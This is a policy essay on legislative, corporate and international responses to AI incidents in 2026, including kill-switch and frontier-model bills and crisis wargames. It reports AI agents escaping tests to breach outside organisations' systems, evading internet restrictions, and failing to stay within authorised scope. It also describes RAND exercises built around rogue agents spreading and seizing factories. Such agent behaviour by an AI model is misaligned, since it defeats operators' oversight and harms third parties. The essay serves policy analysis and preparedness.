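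The German polls asked different questions, so the fall from 81% to 34% exaggerates how many people changed their minds. It is also hard to say how long the effect of Fukushima would have lasted by itself, because opinion may have changed in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and soaring energy prices, rather than because memories of Fukushima had faded. Germany's policy outlasted public support for it, since the reactors closed when most people wanted to keep nuclear power.

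## How companies and governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 alarmed governments but did little physical harm, so they are only a partial test of what a shock would do. By early December, nearly all the responses that cited the incidents were voluntary measures or bills that Congress had not passed. Most of the binding measures were under way before Hugging Face announced the breach of its systems on 16 July.

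| Date in 2026 | Response | Status | Under way before 16 July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | US order on early access to new models | Voluntary for companies | Yes |
| 12 June | US suspends foreign access to two Anthropic models | Binding | Yes |
| 6 July | Illinois AI law signed | Binding, enacted | Yes |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Yes, in draft |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Yes, in draft |
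| 27 July | EU postpones duties for high-risk AI | Binding, enacted | Yes |
| August–September | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and tests | Voluntary | No |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower development | Voluntary | No |
| 25 September | US–China channel for AI incidents | Political commitment | Unclear |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary | Apparently not |
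| 16 October | US guidance on "control incidents" | Voluntary | Yes, in part |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | Takes effect in January | Scheduled election |
| 19 November | Outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act | Proposed | No |

The European Union's new law, which postponed duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, came into force six days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried out the attack. This is not evidence that incidents weaken rules, because European institutions had been negotiating the delay for months. Nor is the Illinois law evidence that incidents strengthen rules, since it was signed ten days before Hugging Face's announcement.

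Twenty weeks is also a short time for legislation. The Patriot Act took less, but Dodd-Frank took far longer.

### Pauses and shelved releases

The companies made the quickest practical changes. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had stopped the hacking tests it ran with outside partners and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

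Both companies decided for themselves when to resume. On 1 September OpenAI classed its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety rules. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with restrictions on the most advanced hacking functions.

After more incidents, OpenAI went further and paused other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. In one of those incidents, on 20 September, an agent in training got around internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a planned product usually costs a company more than a fortnight's delay does, so this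 is the best evidence from 2026 that developers can change course without a law requiring it. But the failed tests would have been a reason to hold the model back even if nobody had heard of the Hugging Face breach.

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. He committed Anthropic to the first proposal, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Unlike admitting evaluators, coordinating a slowdown requires other companies to take part, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a slowdown. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), many AI leaders said in the autumn that governments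 could play a crucial role in supervising development. It was unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

### The directive of 12 June

The US government took its firmest action of the year on 12 June, before the public knew about the Hugging Face breach, when it suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, attributes the suspension to the models' advanced ability to hack and says the Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". Anthropic did not disclose until 30 July that Mythos 5 had broken into real systems during a test, so the public case in June was based on what the models could do.

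The main criticism is that an export law was the wrong tool, because such laws control which foreigners may obtain a technology, and an American criminal could misuse the same model. Lieu's office says the order shut the models down, which goes further than a ban on foreign users. Both descriptions could be accurate if Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its customers were foreign.

In the directive's defence, Commerce could use an existing power at once, whereas a new law would have taken months. Officials can also withdraw an order more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The directive did not end the product line, and Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Still, the directive is the kind of borrowed measure that Romano criticises in crisis laws.

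### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* dates OpenAI's disclosure to 21 July, two days earlier. The text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so the sponsors already had a bill when the breach gave them an occasion to promote it.

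The bill would apply to companies that sell access to an AI system, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used more than $100 million of computing power to develop it. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the system and cut off particular users, and would have to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it.

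After such an incident, the department could order a company to slow or shut down the system. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but this would not suspend the order. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws.) Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they attacked a real company. But the bill would probably still not cover the unreleased model, because it has no customers and earns no revenue. The bill might cover GPT-5.6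 Sol, the other model involved.

The bill does not fit the June case any better. Homeland Security could issue an order only after deciding that a covered incident had occurred, such as an AI system sabotaging an attempt to shut it down, or its unintended behaviour killing at least 10 people or doing $100 million in damage. A model that is very good at hacking does not meet any of the conditions on that basis alone. As introduced, the bill would probably not have allowed an order in either event, although Lieu's office claims that it addresses the problems behind both.

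The testing exclusion has a sensible purpose, because testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour and a company that had to report every bad result might run fewer tests. Congress could avoid discouraging tests and still cover a case like Hugging Face by counting any incident that affects systems outside the test. Homeland Security could not make this change itself, because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems but not of an incident.

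Haste may therefore have affected the last two days more than the drafting. The public did not learn until 21 July that the breach had begun in an OpenAI test. The sponsors then made the breach one of their two main examples and left the exclusion unchanged.

The bill has no sunset clause and would exempt companies' confidential reports from freedom-of-information laws. Congress would receive a report on every shutdown order, which would avoid some of the secrecy that weakened its reviews of the Patriot Act, but it might not learn about incidents that led to no order.

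The bill gained support slowly. PolicyRisk's *HR9917* lists ten cosponsors who joined between 15 September and 5 October, nine of them Democrats. Congress is usually away in August, which explains part of the delay, but those weeks also brought OpenAI's second pause and the White House accord. Some supporters did not regard the summer's events as a crisis. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question".

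### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) also reached the House on 23 July. Its origins predate the breach, but it fits the breach better than the Kill Switch Act does. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a draft on 4 June to collect comments from experts and the public (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Mollenkamp, of CQ Roll Call, reported that the draft ran to 269 pages and included three years of federal preemption, during which federal law would displace state laws on AI development.

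The July bill turned one part of that draft into legislation, as Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. One of them, Scott Peters, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that comments from researchers and civil society groups had improved the bill. The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stamped 22 July, so the sponsors had time to make small changes after OpenAI's disclosure but hardly enough to write a new bill.

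| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents during tests | Excluded | Loss of control included; some deception during tests excluded |
| Models used only inside a company | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | $1 million a day for each reporting violation |
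| State AI laws | No general preemption | Preempts some new state duties |

The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty would therefore probably have applied to the Hugging Face breach, although the bill does not define "loss of control". It would not have made OpenAI report much sooner. The 72-hour deadline starts when a developer knows enough to believe that an incident has happened, and OpenAI announced the attack one day after tracing it to its agents on 20 July. Such a deadline helps when a company knows about an incident and keeps quiet, but not when the company hasn't looked for one.

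Other parts of the bill would partly fill that gap. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own safety rules. Licensed outside organisations would also judge, at least every six months, whether the very largest developers' rules were adequate, including for models used only internally.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Commerce Department would review that threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. If better methods let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the rules would not cover it until Congress changed the law. Bommasani and colleagues advise keeping such thresholds adjustable, which makes more sense if regulators can move them in both directions.

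The breach influenced the bill more clearly after it was introduced. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 24 August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models because of the Hugging Face incident. Such rules would address the failure itself, not just the reporting of it.

By November Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would require more incident reporting, add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats had just won both chambers, so Trahan could expect to depend less on Republican votes. The election may explain the change on state laws better than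 the breach does.

### The accord and the October guidance

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows.) Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
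2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the rest and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits while meeting very different standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

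The incidents almost certainly influenced the wording of the four-point AI accord. The companies promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They also accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops.

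But the voluntary approach predates the breach. On 2 June Trump signed an order that encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In a coalition letter that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. The group argued that lawmakers needed to see the framework to write it into law.

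On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue. Like the 1963 US-Soviet hotline, the channel is narrow and was quick to set up. The incidents may have been only one reason for the agreement, since none of the summer's best-known breaches set the two countries against each other and the leaders also had trade and military matters to discuss.

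On 16 October three federal agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight set by their operator. The definition excludes attacks that a criminal tells an agent to carry out, but it includes attacks by agents that have escaped from a test, which the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out.

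The agencies had some groundwork in place before July. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the guidance to a White House plan from July 2025. NIST also held a workshop with more than 400 participants on 14 May, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The workshop covered many kinds of AI incidents, including misuse and attacks on AI systems, whereas the October practices focus on agents that act without instructions during training and testing. The summer's incidents may have led the agencies to finish that part of the work first.

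One criticism of the guidance is that it neglects victims. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at Mitiga, a security company with a commercial interest in victims buying more protection, points out that none of the organisations known to have been breached was training or testing agents at the time. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that do. They do advise developers to notify anyone affected, but OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the intrusion into its Medicare portal.

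Voluntary guidance can also gain legal weight indirectly. In National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, lawyers predict that the recommended practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. A company that ignored them and then caused harm would have more trouble defending itself in court.

### The dispute over binding rules

The administration's argument against binding rules starts with international competition. The Associated Press reports that Trump considers AI critical to that competition and a driver of the American stock market, and that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. On this view, strict American rules would slow the companies the United States depends on but not their Chinese competitors.

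The White House also wants a single set of rules. Its March proposals to Congress would preempt state laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, an entry in a database of AI policies. A company that had to satisfy 50 states could spend much of its effort on conflicting paperwork. The proposals also called for protecting children and preventing a surge in electricity costs, according to the Associated Press. In June, before the breach, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements for companies.

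The events of the summer partly support the administration's position. The agents did little physical harm. The companies published detailed accounts and paused training, and OpenAI also shelved a release. Voluntary standards can also change within weeks, and the October guidance says to expect its details to keep changing as new technical solutions emerge. A mandatory rule written in July would have been based on an incomplete account of the breach, because the detailed reports appeared only on 26 August. A duty to report could also discourage companies from investigating, since they would have to disclose more if they found more.

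Supporters of binding rules draw the opposite conclusion from the same record. The companies decided what to disclose, when to disclose it and when to resume, and a developer with less money or more aggressive rivals might decide differently. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. A law would also bind companies that refused to sign the accord.

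Supporters of regulation dispute that it would slow the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group backing the Kill Switch Act, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust a system that its developer can stop. This argument is plausible when banks and hospitals are buying AI, but less so when developers are racing to build the most capable model, where being early is an advantage. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, which weakens the claim that such rules would severely harm the leading companies. The rules could still burden smaller companies more.

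The administration's objections are much stronger against detailed technical requirements than against incident reporting. A duty to report would not lock in a particular technology, because engineers could still design their systems as they like, and it would cost little compared with training a frontier model. It could discourage companies from investigating incidents, but that risk is manageable if they also have to accept outside audits. Competition with China is a weak reason to let a company wait three months before telling another government that an agent has been in that government's systems.

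### Polls before and after the breach

The breach does not seem to have changed Americans' views on the speed of AI development much. In a Pew survey from February 2026, 63% thought that AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll from September, two months after the breach, 64% thought that it had been developing "too fast", according to the Associated Press. Because the two polls asked different questions, comparing them could miss a change of several points, but a sharp turn against AI would probably have shown up.

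Neither poll could show whether people had started to care more about a view they already held.

Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The press release gives neither the poll's date nor the wording of the question. The figure is weak evidence of support for this particular bill, because few people would object to an off switch for a dangerous machine if nobody mentioned its drawbacks. Without an earlier poll using the same question, it also cannot show that the breach changed voters' opinions.

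An NBC exit poll in November came closer to measuring priorities. According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the finding combines two subjects, so voters angry about local electricity bills, worried about losing their jobs or frightened by rogue agents could all have given the same answer. Electricity costs were already prominent enough in March for the White House to include them in its proposals to Congress, and many candidates campaigned on data centres.

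Purser said in December that she was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier, because the public was more engaged and several states were passing laws aggressively. The incidents may have contributed to the public's engagement, but the states' push began before them. New York had settled the final form of its AI safety law, the RAISE Act, by April, although it does not take effect until January 2027.

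### The midterms and the lame-duck Congress

The Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate on 3 November. The president's party nearly always loses House seats in midterm elections, so AI isn't needed to explain a Democratic gain, but it may have contributed to the size of this one.

The new majorities make a binding law more likely but don't guarantee one. If senators filibuster, a bill needs 60 votes, so the Democrats would have to persuade at least four Republicans. They would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a Trump veto if every member voted, including up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

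Lieu hoped to avoid the wait by passing his bill in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress in January, and told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that this could be done. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November, but a week later the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

The number of other proposals was growing. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence, and several members of Congress wanted mandatory incident reports and continuous independent testing. In early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could become part of a final law. Lawmakers had not agreed whether federal rules should preempt state ones, and Lieu said he would reject any bill that stopped states from going further. More than two dozen House members from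 both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future AI malfunctions and inform Congress's response.

The government responded much faster to a different AI controversy that autumn. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US officials had linked Nvidia's chief executive to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, a former executive at a company already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Within 18 days the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese companies that rent restricted chips abroad. A week later it put export restrictions on the company at the centre of the story. House leaders of both parties also supported adding chip controls to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

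That scandal didn't physically hurt anyone either, but it involved a foreign rival. The Commerce Department already had clear authority over chip exports, and several chip bills were pending in Congress. No federal agency had comparable authority over AI agents that escape from a company's own tests, and the two main bills on frontier models differed on whether such an escape should count as an incident.

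## Crisis exercises and plans made in advance

Governments could decide who may do what in an AI emergency before the next one happens. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, expect US policy on advanced AI to develop mainly through crises, because AI's effects are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. They therefore run games in which officials and experts practise responding to a crisis. The games show fairly clearly what officials would lack in an AI crisis, but they are much weaker evidence that a plan would improve decisions.

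### RAND's Robot Insurgency game

Girven, a member of RAND's team, says it had run 52 games using nine scenarios by October 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on one scenario that four groups played over two months from spring 2025. Each group of 11 to 14 people spent two hours acting as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

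The game starts with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar ones, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

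In the first half, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks, which a government that had already mobilised against China would have found very hard to get. Fear of further attacks also pushed players towards more aggressive measures. They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might control.

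All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable machines and disconnect critical infrastructure, but they doubted the government could do it and didn't know which systems were most at risk. When they learned about the rogue agents, they all wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wished they already had a private channel to Beijing. The US–China channel announced in September 2026 may partly fill that gap.

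Some players in every group wanted plans for quickly developing AI for cyberdefence, so even people who have just been told that AI agents are attacking their country may want more AI. The players asked for five kinds of plan, and none was a law restraining AI developers. But the exercise hardly tests lawmaking, because the players advise a president and Congress has no part in the game.

### Other exercises

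European officials had similar difficulties in a less extreme scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government has publicly funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Then an equally capable model appears that anyone can download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer is no longer enough.

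The officials in the exercise spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had made a mistake. They also saw the crisis as a chance to get money and political support for lasting institutions. This fits the view that a survivable shock would help governance, although participants in an exercise don't have to find the money.

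AI companies run private exercises too. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for the political reaction to a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months, but OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives believed Congress could not pass regulation at the time, and they wanted to shape the laws it would turn to after a catastrophe.

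### Games as evidence

The four Robot Insurgency groups agreed on much of what they lacked, but the method makes their agreement weaker evidence. RAND wrote the scenario, mostly invited people who already worked on AI or were interested in it, and had note-takers record the capabilities players wanted, including those the discussion only implied, so the exercise was almost certain to produce a long list of missing capabilities. The players also faced no voters or lawsuits, and two hours is too short to reproduce the exhaustion of a real crisis.

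The games also didn't compare groups with a plan to groups without one. Smith and colleagues suggest future runs in which players can identify the attacker quickly, or start with a prepared response and criticise it. If RAND gave a plan to some groups at random, it could test whether preparation changes what people decide. It would still be hard to tell whether a real government would follow the plan under political pressure.

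### Who would decide, and for how long

A usable emergency plan has to specify who decides, what triggers the decision, what powers it brings and when they end. Most plans for AI are far less definite on these points than American law is for the electricity grid. If the president declares a grid security emergency, for example because of a cyberattack, the energy secretary can order power companies to protect the grid. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it only if the president confirms in writing that the emergency continues.

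China already includes AI in its emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. In September, a national standards committee issued non-binding guidelines that sort incidents into four levels of severity and cover the four phases of China's emergency system: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

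Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, want regulators to require developers to publish a frontier safety policy and test their models for dangerous abilities before release. The policy sets out the safeguards a developer will add if a model reaches a given dangerous ability. These policies serve the first two phases of the Chinese system. Zhang and colleagues compare them to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and concede that response and recovery need other measures. During a blackout, such a policy would give officials little more than a record of the developer's tests and a list of promised safeguards.

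Loss of control has had less official attention. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Developers would then prepare ways to contain a system and rehearse how to escalate a warning, while governments would consider making incident reports mandatory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a five-level scale that could supply such a threshold. At the highest level, corrective measures no longer work and there is large-scale harm, so a plan would have to take effect well before that level is reached.

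A company or agency also needs to know what others will do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned response to each one and what would trigger that response. The authority could then look for conflicts and gaps. For example, if two power companies planned to rely on the same cloud provider's engineers, they could find out before a crisis. Participants might also put up bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met.

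The most far-reaching proposal is MIRI's "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour using it because they think superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, but they argue that even people who disagree should want the option. Much of the design is still undecided. They ask whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, who would be in the chain of command, how many false alarms would be acceptable, and how to stop someone from using the switch to seize power. They also ask how governments could turn a warning shot into lasting improvements instead of "shallow, local patches".

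| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Power | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Developers, with regulators controlling registration | A model reaches a dangerous ability | Extra safeguards or no release | Until safeguards are adequate |
| Somani and colleagues | Developers, with governments receiving reports | Signs of loss of control, still to be defined | Containing the system | No limit in the main recommendations |
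| Mengesha | Each company or agency | The trigger in its own plan | Powers it already has | Left to each plan |
| Barnett and Scher | A national government, the UN Security Council or a group of states | Still an open question | A worldwide halt | Possibly decades |

None of these proposals is as specific as the grid law. The two with the clearest triggers leave most decisions to companies. The proposal that would grant the most power leaves open who should hold it. The AI Kill Switch Act is closer to the grid law because it specifies a department, a list of incidents and a power to shut systems down.

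### Four safeguards against haste

Legislators can draft bills before a shock, when critics have time to find the mistakes, but they have to guess what will happen. A law about agents that act without orders would do little to stop a criminal using a downloaded model, and the Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the breach its sponsors used to promote it. Drafters could test each bill against several scenarios and start with measures that help whatever the cause, such as backup controls for power stations. It also matters who writes the draft, because if AI companies have the only finished text when Congress wants to vote, it may pass with whatever exceptions they wanted.

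Sunset clauses let legislators act quickly and reconsider later, which is why Romano wants them in financial laws that Congress passes in a crisis. But emergency powers can outlast the emergency if renewal becomes a habit. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. The emergency President Carter declared in 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, was still in force more than 45 years later. The president both holds the powers and decides whether to keep them, so the expiry date does little to limit their use.

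For AI, an order to shut down a system could instead expire after a few weeks unless Congress voted to extend it. A duty to report incidents should probably continue unless Congress voted to end it, because it gives officials little power to abuse and companies would have a reason to lobby to let it expire.

Congress would be less likely to legislate against the wrong cause if an independent investigation came before permanent rules. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month and a final one after a year or two. It can recommend rules but not impose them. A similar board for AI would need the power to obtain logs and models from companies. Otherwise it would depend on the companies' own accounts, as the European officials did.

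By the time investigators finish, however, the chance to pass new rules may be gone, and companies that want no rules can cite the investigation as a reason to delay them. A government can also end an inquiry it dislikes. In January 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. Congress could pass temporary rules immediately and set a date for a vote on permanent ones, so that some rules would be in place even if the investigation were slow or cancelled.

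Triggers agreed in advance would save officials from arguing about whether they face a crisis, but the triggers have to be accurate. Suppose officials receive 1,000 incident reports a year, two of which require a shutdown. A trigger that catches both but misfires on 1% of the others would cause roughly 12 shutdowns, about ten of them unnecessary. After a few false alarms, officials might start ignoring it. A sensible plan would use a sensitive trigger for easy steps, such as saving logs, and require much stronger evidence for a shutdown.

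Companies also abandon triggers when keeping them would hurt their business. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, but dropped the promise in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that it cited collective action problems, meaning that one company's restraint achieves little if others carry on. They also note that eight of the 20 companies that promised at a 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks have not done so. Mengesha expects companies to resist written triggers because they limit managers' freedom under competitive pressure. With a bond, a company would lose money by breaking its promise, though it could still do so if it stood to gain more. A legal trigger that applied to every developer would remove much of the excuse that others will carry on, at least within one country.

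### Illustration: a week without power

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose criminals use AI to break into the control systems of several American electricity companies, and ten million people lose power for a week. At first, nobody else knows that the criminals used a commercial AI service to study the companies' networks and a downloaded model to carry out the attack.

On the first day, the energy secretary can order power companies to protect the rest of the grid because the law already allows it. With no other plans in place, officials phone AI companies one by one, and each company decides what to look for and what to disclose. Someone leaks a guess that China is responsible. The White House stretches an existing law to order the largest AI companies to suspend their agents, including some that engineers are using to find the malicious code.

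If plans are already in place, AI companies must save their logs and search them for signs of the attack when a blackout affects more than a million people. An attack that cut off only 900,000 people would not trigger this duty. Officials use the channel to Beijing before they accuse anyone. A 14-day order blocks suspicious accounts but leaves the services running. The power may not come back any sooner, since engineers still have to repair the equipment.

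A month later, without plans, Congress passes the bill that happens to be furthest along, which requires permanent licences for commercial AI agents. Few members know that the attack came from a downloaded model. With plans, members learn from an interim report that the logs contain the criminals' research but not the attack. Congress saw no need to extend the order on accounts, so it lapsed after 14 days. Congress now passes a two-year law, which it had debated before the blackout, on incident reports and backup controls. Some members object, perhaps rightly, that the law is too weak and that the public will soon lose interest.

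A year later, in the scenario without plans, commercial developers are paying for licences, but anyone can still download the model that the criminals used. In the scenario with plans, the final report has identified that model and the poor security at the electricity companies, so Congress knows what it would need to fix. But fewer voters are asking it to act, and the developers of downloadable models are lobbying against new rules. The temporary law gives Congress another year to decide, though it could still let the law expire without replacing it.
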